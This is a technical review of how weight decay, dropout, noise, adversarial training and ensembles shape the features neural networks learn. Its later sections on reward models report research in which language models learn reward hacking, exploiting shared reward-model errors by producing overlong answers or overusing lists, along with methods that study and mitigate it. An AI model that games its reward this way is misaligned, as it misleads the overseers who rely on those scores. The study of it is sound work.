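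- **Strength of weight decay.** The critical size depends on which circuit is more efficient, so the strength of weight decay should not alter it. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the network may end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, and one of them levelled off at 83% accuracy.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive result. The smaller dataset contained no new or contradictory examples, so it is hard to see why the network would stop using a perfect rule unless memorising had become more efficient. The semi-grokking result is weaker evidence because the theory allowed it but did not require it. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting point.

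The main objection is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits. They also note that modular addition is unusual in having one clear rule and one clear alternative. A language model has many circuits for spelling, grammar and facts, and their efficiencies vary widely, so weight decay would probably not produce such a clean switch between circuits.

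### When some of the labels are wrong

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, repeated the modular addition task with random answers for 10% of the training examples. Their network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. The result depended strongly on weight decay:

| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorised correct and random answers, failed on new questions |
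| 0.0001 | Memorised the random answers and learned the rule |
| 0.0005 | Learned the rule and forgot the random answers |
| 0.001 | Failed to learn |

With weight decay of 0.0005, most neurons shrank towards zero and a few grew. Each neuron that grew responded mainly to one Fourier frequency, a wave that repeats a whole number of times around the clock of 113 numbers. Combining a wave for *a* with one for *b* gives a wave for *a* + *b*, so the same neuron helps with every question. Wang and colleagues split the forces on these neurons by source and found that nearly all the growth came from the correctly labelled examples.

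Their theory explains why weight decay acts as a threshold. Let u, v and z be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. While the weights are small and the waves are aligned, u changes at a rate of roughly

du/dt = C·v·z − λu

where C depends on the data, and v and z follow the same pattern. If all three equal r, then dr/dt = Cr² − λr. The frequency grows if r is above λ/C and dies out otherwise. Most neurons start with no frequency strong enough, and random labels give them no consistent push in any direction. The theory covers only the early stage of training, but in a small test with seven numbers it predicted the final frequency of 93% of the neurons that settled on one.

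These results are compatible with Varma and colleagues' finding that the strength of weight decay makes no difference, because in their experiments either circuit could fit every label. Here the rule cannot produce the random answers, so the network also has to memorise them, and under stronger weight decay the penalty for doing so outweighs the improvement in fit. The strength of weight decay therefore matters most for exceptions, and it has the same effect whether an exception is an error or true.

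### Where input noise and weight decay part

In the two-weight network, input noise penalises the squared slope of the function, (ab)², while weight decay penalises a² + b². Two choices of weights that compute the same function therefore have the same noise penalty but can have different weight decay penalties.

Input noise and weight decay can penalise memorising differently. If the training examples lie far apart compared with the noise, a network can store each answer on its own small plateau, where the output doesn't change when the input moves slightly. Input noise hardly penalises this, but weight decay does, because storing thousands of plateaus takes a lot of weight. In modular addition, by contrast, the rule is as sensitive as possible, because changing either number always changes the answer, yet computing it takes only small weights. Weight decay also didn't lower the order of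 the concept in modular addition. Neither number alone gives any information about the answer, so the rule and the memorised table are both second-order.

Haris and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, replacing some of the input tokens at random and rewarding it for giving similar outputs before and after. Grokking took about 3,300 training steps instead of 4,500, although a preference for insensitive functions might be expected to delay learning such a rule. They don't explain why, and they compared runs from the same random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

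Smaller weights tend to make a network less sensitive. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, added noise to networks that had already learned to recognise digits. Noise in early layers did the most damage, because it grew with the mean squared size of the weights in each later layer. Weight decay can reduce sensitivity by shrinking these weights, but weight size and sensitivity are only loosely related, as modular addition shows.

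The link to order is also loose. Suppose a ReLU unit and its outgoing weight should produce 1 when ten inputs are all 1. The unit can add up the inputs, which is a first-order solution. It can also subtract 9 from their sum and output 0 if the result is negative. This detects all ten inputs jointly, so it is a tenth-order concept. With all ten present, the squared gradient is 0.1 for the sum and 10 for the joint detector, a hundredfold difference. If weight decay ignores the subtracted constant, as it often does, the smallest total squared weight is 0.63 for the sum and 6.3 for the detector, a tenfold difference. This may help explain why Lengerich and colleagues found that weight decay weakened high-order interactions only modestly.

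The penalties also affect rare concepts differently. With mild input noise, the joint detector adds to the loss mainly on examples where all ten inputs are present, which are also the examples where it is useful. If such examples become rarer, the benefit and the penalty shrink together. The weight-decay penalty stays the same whether the detector is active on half of the examples or on one in a million. A network can therefore keep a detector for a rare combination like the drug warning under mild input noise, but lose it under weight decay.

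## Does training under disturbance give cleaner features, or only fewer?

One obstacle to reading a network's features directly is that features in superposition overlap. Training under disturbance might reduce the overlap, because noise makes overlapping features harder to tell apart. In the toy model's pentagon of five features in two units, an active feature produces a signal of about 0.3 along a neighbour's direction, and the neighbour itself would produce 1. If the directions were perpendicular, the first signal would be 0. With a threshold halfway between the two values and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, the model would mistake an absent neighbour for a present one about 4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for perpendicular directions.

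A network could respond to disturbance by making its features perpendicular to each other. But a layer of two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the network would have to drop three of its five features. A network can therefore get cleaner features without losing any only if the layer has at least as many units as features.

### Dropout lowers the count

Bereska and colleagues trained networks on three parity problems, each on four bits, and found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half. The networks had 16 to 128 hidden units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. The number of effective features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, most sharply in narrow networks.

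Accuracy also fell, which makes the result hard to interpret. Computing parity requires every bit, so a network that loses one can only guess. A network that no longer solved one of the three problems would have fewer features and lower accuracy, but its remaining features might be no cleaner.

The measure can also fall when no feature disappears. If one of ten features takes half the activation and the other nine split the rest equally, the measure is exactly 6. Dropout might lower the measure this way, by concentrating activation on the most reliable features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

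### Mixed neurons without overlapping features

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that dropout makes individual neurons harder to interpret. They treat each layer as a noisy communication channel with capacity C. If the code has no redundancy, dropout destroys a fraction D of the information at every layer, leaving only C(1 − D)^N after N layers. A redundant code lets later layers restore what earlier ones lost, so the network keeps about C(1 − D). With 20% dropout and five layers, a redundant code therefore keeps about 80% of the capacity instead of 33%. Marshall and Kirchner trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input, and found that information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, so the network had evidently learned some form of error correction.

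Redundancy spreads each feature over several neurons, so each neuron takes part in several features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with the first feature in the direction (1, 1) and the second in the direction (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are perpendicular.

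Dropout can therefore make neurons more mixed and reduce superposition at the same time. A sparse autoencoder can represent a feature spread over four neurons as a single direction, so the copies need not raise the feature count, but they do use up some of the layer's capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes features as competing for this limited capacity. Bereska and colleagues propose that copying the important features displaces the less important ones, though they didn't test this separately. The capacity formula is consistent with their proposal, because even the best redundant code carries less information than the same layer would without dropout.

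Someone who inspects one neuron at a time will find more mixed neurons, but someone who looks at a whole layer may find the network easier to interpret. Marshall and Kirchner found that with more dropout, random projections of the activations explained more of the variation in the input, which suggests that the network had encoded broad properties of the image more simply.

### What dropout does in the toy model

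In small informal experiments, adding dropout to the hidden units of Elhage and colleagues' toy model generally reduced superposition. With five features, two hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.4, the model never represented more than four features, however rarely the features occurred. Those four formed two opposed pairs.

The geometry of the pentagon may explain this. One of its features has a strength of 0.31 in the first unit and 0.95 in the second. If dropout removes the second unit, the remaining signal points in the direction of a neighbouring feature, so if the model outputs any feature, it will be the wrong one. When each opposed pair has its own unit, dropout can still erase a feature, but it can't make it look like one from the other pair.

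This also favors features that line up with individual neurons, and in the toy models they did so at dropout rates from roughly 40 or 50% upward. At low rates they tended not to, perhaps because spreading a feature over two units keeps it from vanishing completely when one is dropped. These models have very few units and little room for spare copies, which may be why heavy dropout produced neurons with clearer meanings here but not in Marshall and Kirchner's account.

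An exception to the reduction in superposition occurred when features were usually present and differed in importance. Dropout then led the model to represent the less important features weakly instead of ignoring them.

Models with dropout also reconstructed their inputs less accurately. The lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the reduction in superposition, because a model trained without dropout to the same error still had much more superposition.

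### Random noise and specialised neurons

Noise injection has a longer record of producing neurons that look specialised. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) reported that Gaussian noise and dropout both made neurons respond to fewer inputs and made their activations less correlated. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, found that training on noisy data produces neurons that fire rarely and specialise in the features that vary most across the dataset.

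This fits the linear model in the previous section, where input noise reduced the weights on low-variance features the most. The specialisation may therefore come partly from losing these features.

A neuron that fires rarely may still represent several features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that regularisation and noise can produce such neurons, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can assign two unrelated features to the same neuron by chance, and if the two never occur together, training puts little pressure on the network to separate them.

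### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging small change to each input, which it searches for again at every step. This makes overlap much more costly. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. An attacker who changes each of those by 0.1, a total change of size 1, adds

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

to the feature's reading, as much as if the feature were fully present. Random changes of the same size would typically move the reading by only about 0.1.

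Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in both directions using the toy model with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units. A represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so they estimated the number of features per unit by summing the squared weights and dividing by the number of units.

The first experiment varied superposition by changing how often the features occurred. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposed pairs. The second experiment trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these models were less vulnerable and had less superposition than the first ones.

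In the example Gorton and Lewis illustrate, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Dropping features is enough to produce this difference, without making the remaining ones any cleaner. If a model drops 30 of its 100 features, only 49% of the pairs remain, so the average overlap halves even if the remaining features don't change.

Some evidence suggests that how features are arranged also matters. Robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements are harder to attack than others. However, the arrangements in robust and ordinary models looked very similar.

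Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in real networks indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs to resist attacks of different strengths. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation for it. But the activations of robust networks might vary mainly along a few strong directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the remaining features overlap.

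### Which features disappear?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding brittle features. To test this, Elimadi trained toy models on data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped all 70 weak features and kept all 30 strong ones. Ordinary training dropped no features at two of these levels.

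The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made it likely. The attack was 10% of the size of the average input, or about 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. A weak feature at full strength was only 0.2, so the attack was several times larger than it needed to be to erase or counterfeit one. A strong feature was much too large for the attack to do either. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features much smaller than the attack, but real brittle features, like the faint CIFAR-10 pattern in the previous section, need not be small in total.

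Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. Outside that range, both methods dropped most features when features were common and kept all of them when features were very rare.

Two supporting measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Elimadi reports that superposition and "representational power" fell together, but they had to, because the second is the first multiplied by the number of hidden units. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with others than the kept ones did, but the printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units with one another. Comparing the 100 features would require WᵀW. Even with that correction, a dropped feature's direction would mean little because the feature has almost no weight.

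### Networks with room to spare

If adversarial training always worked by removing brittle features, the number of features should always fall. Bereska and colleagues found that it can also rise. They trained networks of many sizes against attacks of increasing strength and counted effective features in each layer:

| Networks and task | Largest reported change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST | Rose to 2 times the baseline |
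| Small networks, all ten classes | Fell by 60% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Fell by 50% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, deep layers | Rose to 4 times the baseline |

Whether networks gained or lost features depended on how much capacity they had for the task. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features however easy the task was, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. ResNet-18's deep layers gained features at normal width, but not at a quarter of that width.

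A difference in spare capacity helps to reconcile these results with the toy-model studies. Gorton and Lewis's toy model has to fit 100 features into 20 units, so the only easy way to reduce overlap is to drop some of them. A wide network on an easy task has room for more features, and Bereska and colleagues suggest that it adds defensive ones, which would make it more robust.

Nobody has yet shown that the additional features are defensive or easier for a person to understand. More features in the same number of neurons also means more superposition, so these networks became both more robust and more compressed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that overlap is the main cause of vulnerability. The pattern also has exceptions. With three classes, a moderate attack sometimes raised the count and a stronger one lowered it, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class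 ones. Bereska and colleagues describe their applications as exploratory.

The two studies of ResNet-18 still partly disagree. Gorton and Lewis infer less superposition in robust networks, whereas Bereska and colleagues measure large increases in the deep layers. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, a much harder dataset than the CIFAR-10 used by Bereska and colleagues, so their network may have had less spare capacity. The studies also used different measures, reconstruction error and the number of effective features, which need not change together.

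### Are the remaining features easier to read?

Having fewer features helps a reader only if it makes the network's behaviour easier to explain. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this in GPT-2 Small. Elimadi continued training one copy of the published model normally and others under attacks on the numbers that represent each word. All the copies saw the same billion tokens in the same order.

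The main comparison used the task in which a model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The standard model and the most robust model that passed Elimadi's checks both preferred the right name in over 99% of sentences. The robust model had 26% fewer active sparse-autoencoder features at the relevant words, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower.

Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour by keeping only the most important connections between components, out of 32,491, and replacing the rest with their values on a sentence with the names swapped. The number of connections needed depended on how much of the original preference the circuit had to recover:

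| Preference recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed an eighth as many connections as the standard model for a nearly complete explanation, but the standard model was as easy or easier to work with for a rough one. These figures are coarse because the test only tried certain circuit sizes. Still, the robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in every robust model that passed the checks, and again with a different training corpus.

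This is the best evidence here that training under disturbance can make a computation cleaner, not just smaller, because the model's accuracy on the task hardly changed. Perhaps the standard model's preference depends on a long tail of weak contributions, and adversarial training removes many of them.

The same training made the model worse at another task, predicting a year later than one given in the sentence. The standard model scored 0.67 and the robust model 0.44. The robust model again used fewer features, 360 instead of 563, but here some of the reduction may reflect its poorer performance on the task. Feature counts alone would not have distinguished this case from the earlier one.

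### Are separated features more robust?

The connection could also run the other way, with separated features making a network more robust. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which each class has its own inputs and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They forced the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Successful attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlap between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match).

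When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. A result this clear depends on the artificial task, in which each class has its own separate evidence. In photographs, classes share fur, wheels and backgrounds. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

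Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if the network represents it in a direction perpendicular to those that decide the class, and brittle if it overlaps with them. Ilyas and colleagues instead treat brittleness as a property of a pattern in the data. If Stevinson and colleagues are right, a network with more room to represent features could keep some useful ones that adversarial training would otherwise discard.

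Weight decay may simplify a network's representation while making its features overlap more. When Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer (a transformer that processes image patches) on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay, the number of dimensions that contained 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6. Ten classes can't all have perpendicular directions in six dimensions, and the correlation between the attacks and the pattern of overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation describes the shape of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

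For random disturbances, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary features with two more separated kinds. One came from a sparse autoencoder, and the other from training a network whose activations could not be negative. They froze the features and trained a simple linear classifier on each set, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes:

| Features | Clean data | 90% of training labels wrong | Strong noise on test images |
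|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.1% | 45.7% | 30.7% |
| Non-negative | 66.8% | 48.1% | 33.3% |

Separation barely reduced performance on clean data. It helped substantially when most of the labels were wrong, but only modestly on noisy images, sketches and stylised pictures.

The separated features were still far from having one meaning each. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the images that activated it came from its most common class. This share was 1% for ordinary features (about what chance would give with 100 classes), 7% for the sparse autoencoder and 12% for the non-negative network. The measure is too strict, since a feature for fur should respond to several classes, but it does show that the study compared more mixed features with less mixed ones. The gains may come partly from sparsity itself, since a classifier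 with fewer active inputs has fewer ways to fit wrong labels.

In a toy model with 40 concepts and 20 units, the separated version again had cleaner but fewer features, representing only 20 of the concepts. It was less accurate than the overlapping version on clean data (50% against 58%) but more accurate when 90% of the training labels were wrong (31% against 26%).

Zhang and colleagues also tried a sparse form of LoRA on a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model. After ordinary fine-tuning to classify film reviews, the model's average score for harmful responses rose from 4.8 to 7.9. With the sparse version, it fell to 3.5. On a second dataset of general instructions, the two methods scored almost the same (6.1 and 6.0), so the benefit for safety may depend heavily on the task.

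## Do ensembles remove brittle concepts or outvote them?

The members of an ordinary ensemble train separately and without perturbation, so a brittle concept that helps a network fit the data is just as useful in an ensemble as outside one. Any suppression of that concept has to happen after training, when the ensemble averages its members' predictions.

### What averaging cancels

The interaction effect I(S) is computed by adding and subtracting network scores, so if an ensemble averages its members' scores, its interaction effects are the averages of theirs. This is only approximately true for ensembles of classifiers, which usually average probabilities instead. If only one of five networks has learned a quirk that adds 2 to the log odds, the ensemble's effect is 2/5 = 0.4, but if all five have learned it, the effect is still 2.

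Most errors fall somewhere between these cases. If each member's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between members is ρ, the averaged error of M members has variance

σ² (1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ)

With five members, this is 0.2σ² if their errors are independent and 0.6σ² if ρ = 0.5. In the second case, adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

Outvoting can still help a lot, as it did for the convolutional networks in Izmailov and colleagues' test with ten misleading pixels. But each network in the ensemble still encodes its own brittle concepts just as strongly, so they will affect the predictions if someone later uses that network alone.

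### Members that learn different useful features

Ensemble members can also differ in which useful features they learn. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that this difference makes ensembles of image classifiers more accurate than their individual members. For example, a car is recognisable by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most photographs show all three.

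In their simplest example, each of two classes has two features. Both features are present in 80% of the images, and only one of them in the other 20%. A network quickly learns one feature per class, determined by its random starting weights, which lets it classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other features, so it memorises those images and reaches 100% accuracy in training but only about 90% on new images.

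If each network independently learns one of a class's two features, each with equal probability, an ensemble of five has both with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 94%, and an ensemble of ten with probability 99.8%. When it has both, the ensemble uses more concepts than any of its members.

Distillation can pass this wider set to a single network by training it to match the ensemble's output probabilities instead of the true labels. If a car's headlight looks a little like a cat's eye, the ensemble gives "cat" a small probability. A network that recognises cats only by their ears can't reproduce that probability, so it has to learn about eyes too, even though it already labels every training image correctly.

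Allen-Zhu and Li compared these options on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Network | Single | Ensemble of ten | Distilled into one | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-28-10 (five times as wide) | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 81.8% |

The last column shows results for networks trained together as one model by summing their outputs (ten networks, or four for the widest design). This model is as large as an ensemble of the same networks but gains little or nothing, so the ensemble's benefit depends on training its members separately. This is probably because once one network classifies an image correctly, the others have no error left to learn from.

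In another test, each network received only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer. For one design, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2% for single networks, but only from 79.6% to 78.2% for the ensemble. We would expect this if the channels contain several sets of features that are each sufficient for classification. The formal proof covers only two-layer networks on idealised data.

This account applies to brittle features as well as robust ones. The imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied help classify ordinary test images, so an ensemble could collect them and distillation could pass them on to the student network.

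### Looking inside the members

Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined which features individual networks respond to. They sampled ten versions of a scene classifier by leaving dropout on. For each version, they generated the image that most strongly activated its "farm" output. The images contained different mixtures of barns, tractors, crops and animals.

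Six of the ten versions misclassified a photograph of a farm with no animals in it, and most of those six had generated images with animals. When the researchers pasted a tiny sheep into the photograph, all ten classified it correctly. This edit is more convincing evidence than the generated images alone because it tests whether the networks use the concept.

Grinwald and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-100 classifier at several widths, ten times each. Separate runs of the wider networks produced more similar images. Combining the runs improved accuracy most at the original width and less in wider networks. The gain in the table above shrinks similarly, from 4.8 percentage points to 3.2. If larger networks are generally more alike, their ensembles will have fewer features unique to one network to outvote.

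Relevance maps give evidence both for and against ensembles. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) trained 100 networks to recognise handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. They made one map of the pixels that were relevant to at least 95% of the networks, and another of the pixels that were relevant to at least 5%. All the relevance in the first map was on the digit, compared with 77% in the second, so mostly only a few networks relied on the background.

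But in two other image classifiers, watermarks were highly relevant in at least 95% of the samples. One classifier used Chinese-language watermarks to recognise cartons and monitors, and the other used photographers' watermarks to recognise horses. Each set of samples came from a single trained network, so separately trained networks might agree less, although they would still be trained on the same watermarked images. Agreement between members is evidence that a concept is easy to find in the data, and a watermark can be as easy to find as the object being classified.

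### Reward models as a test

Reward models are a harder test, because a language model trained on their scores can learn to exploit their mistakes. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict them, and then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

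Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained five smaller ones on its preferences. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. If the scores for an answer are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2 and the lowest is 1. The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 0. If all five scores are 6, all three rules give 6.

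When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the true score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the plain mean eventually led to reward hacking, but the two cautious rules did not. To prevent reward hacking during reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving the language model away from its original version.

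These five members differed only in their random seeds for fine-tuning. The large model's preferences counted as correct by definition, so the experiment couldn't include bias in human judgements.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and pretrained five language models from scratch, so that ensemble members could differ in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble chose among several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

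Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Three of the ensemble's five reward models had the same effect when used alone. Summaries from another model doubled in length, while a model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. They suggest that training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar answers, which all the reward models score wrongly in the same way.

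### How search finds the shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much a search can exploit what averaging leaves behind. If v is the variance of the ensemble's averaged error and a system picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the expected overestimate of the winner is at most

√(2v ln K)

apart from any constant error for that question. This assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution. With 32 answers, the limit is 2.6σ for one reward model. It falls to 1.2σ for five with independent errors, but only to 2.0σ if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With correlated errors, an unlimited number of reward models would still leave 1.9σ.

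In a test with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number could be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all four.

They also prove that it is impossible to detect an error shared by all the judges from their scores alone. Suppose every judge overrates long answers by one point. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better, so distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence. Penalizing disagreement therefore cannot catch this kind of error.

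On 120 school mathematics problems, five judges chose among 32 answers written by a small language model. Choosing by the plain mean of their scores gave a correct answer 10% of the time, and the best of five alternative rules gave one 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the noise. Using five judges instead of one raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the judges. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the test could have missed modest differences between the rules.

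Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with unbiased reward models, the trained language model approaches the best possible one at a rate of 1/√n as the ensemble size n grows. If the reward models share a bias, the language model approaches the best model for the biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but mathematical accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

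### Penalising uncertainty

Recent work has also looked for better ways to use uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules are all special cases or approximations of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E(e^(−r/β))

The average is over the possible rewards r for an answer, and a smaller β makes the formula more cautious. It gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, it gives 1.22 at β = 1. Because the matching variance penalty treats the scores as Gaussian, it gives 0, which is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues stress that the formula is only as good as the distribution of rewards behind it. If every member gives the same wrong score, the formula returns that score.

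A cheaper alternative to an ensemble is a Bayesian linear head, one of the methods that *RewardUQ* (2026) compares. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and the reward is θᵀz, with a Gaussian posterior over θ. If the posterior has mean μ and covariance H⁻¹, then

average reward = μᵀz, standard deviation = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Averaging the reward over the posterior gives the same result as an ordinary head with weights μ. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about training updates. Any benefit comes from acting on the standard deviation. But if people favoured long answers throughout the training data, more data would narrow the posterior around a positive weight for length, and the penalty would not correct the bias.

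Other penalties measure how unusual an answer is, which could catch errors that all reward models make on unfamiliar answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises movement in directions that varied little among the fine-tuned model's answers. For a change of 1, the penalty is 0.5 in a direction with standard deviation 2 and 5 in a direction with standard deviation 0.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly subtracts an uncertainty score that should be larger for atypical answers than for typical ones. This might stop summaries from growing to an unusual length. It would probably do less to prevent the overuse of lists, since a single list is not unusual and the problem is only how often they appear.

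*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that lowering the reward when either the model or the underlying human preferences are uncertain cut reward hacking by 93.6% in GridWorld, a simple simulated environment. It is hard to know how much of this reduction would carry over to language models, where the shared errors are subtler.

Almost all these methods leave the reward model's concepts unchanged and adjust only how much its score counts. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to change the concepts themselves in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their Bayesian reward model builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to remove biases towards length or style. They report substantially less reward hacking and better results on data that differs from the training data. However,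 the method relies on sparsity to separate out the unwanted factors, so a strong length bias could remain because it needs only one factor.

Caution in one stage of training can also increase reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept closer to their starting point during offline training, on a fixed dataset, later hacked rewards more when they trained on their own new answers. The proposed cause is that these answers were unlike the data the reward models were trained on.

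### Training members to disagree

If separately trained members all learn the same shortcut, developers can train them to disagree. The usual method is to train every member on the labelled data and penalise agreement on a second, unlabelled set.

The stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues shows how this could work. In the labelled images, location and shape both give the right answer. Suppose the unlabelled images have stars and moons in every corner. If one member uses location, another can disagree with it on those images by using shape. But it could also disagree by counting white pixels, because any difference lowers the penalty. If the unlabelled images had stars and moons only in their usual corners, location and shape would always agree, and a member could disagree only by making mistakes.

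*Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) depends on the same condition, although its ensemble members learn from each other's predictions instead of disagreeing. Networks biased towards shape handled a misleading correlation much better than ordinary ones, and another network could learn from their predictions on unlabelled images that lacked the correlation. Ordinary networks trained on their own predictions for those images hardly improved.

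Suitable unlabelled images may not exist, so Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues generated them in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023). Their diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) could produce new combinations of features that always occurred together in its training images. Ensemble members that learned to disagree on these images relied less on the shortcut. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), a related study of coloured shapes and faces, several members avoided the shortcut, and the generated images worked nearly as well as additional real ones.

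Averaging a member that uses shape with one that uses location would bring the location shortcut back at half strength, so someone has to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes this choice a separate second step. Disagreement among members can produce one without the unwanted concept, but identifying that member requires outside information.

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) avoids the choice by assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. It therefore trains two networks side by side and pushes the second to rely on different parts of the image from the first. The assumption resembles Dagaev and colleagues' distrust of simple solutions, and the method would backfire whenever the wanted concept is easier to learn than the shortcut.

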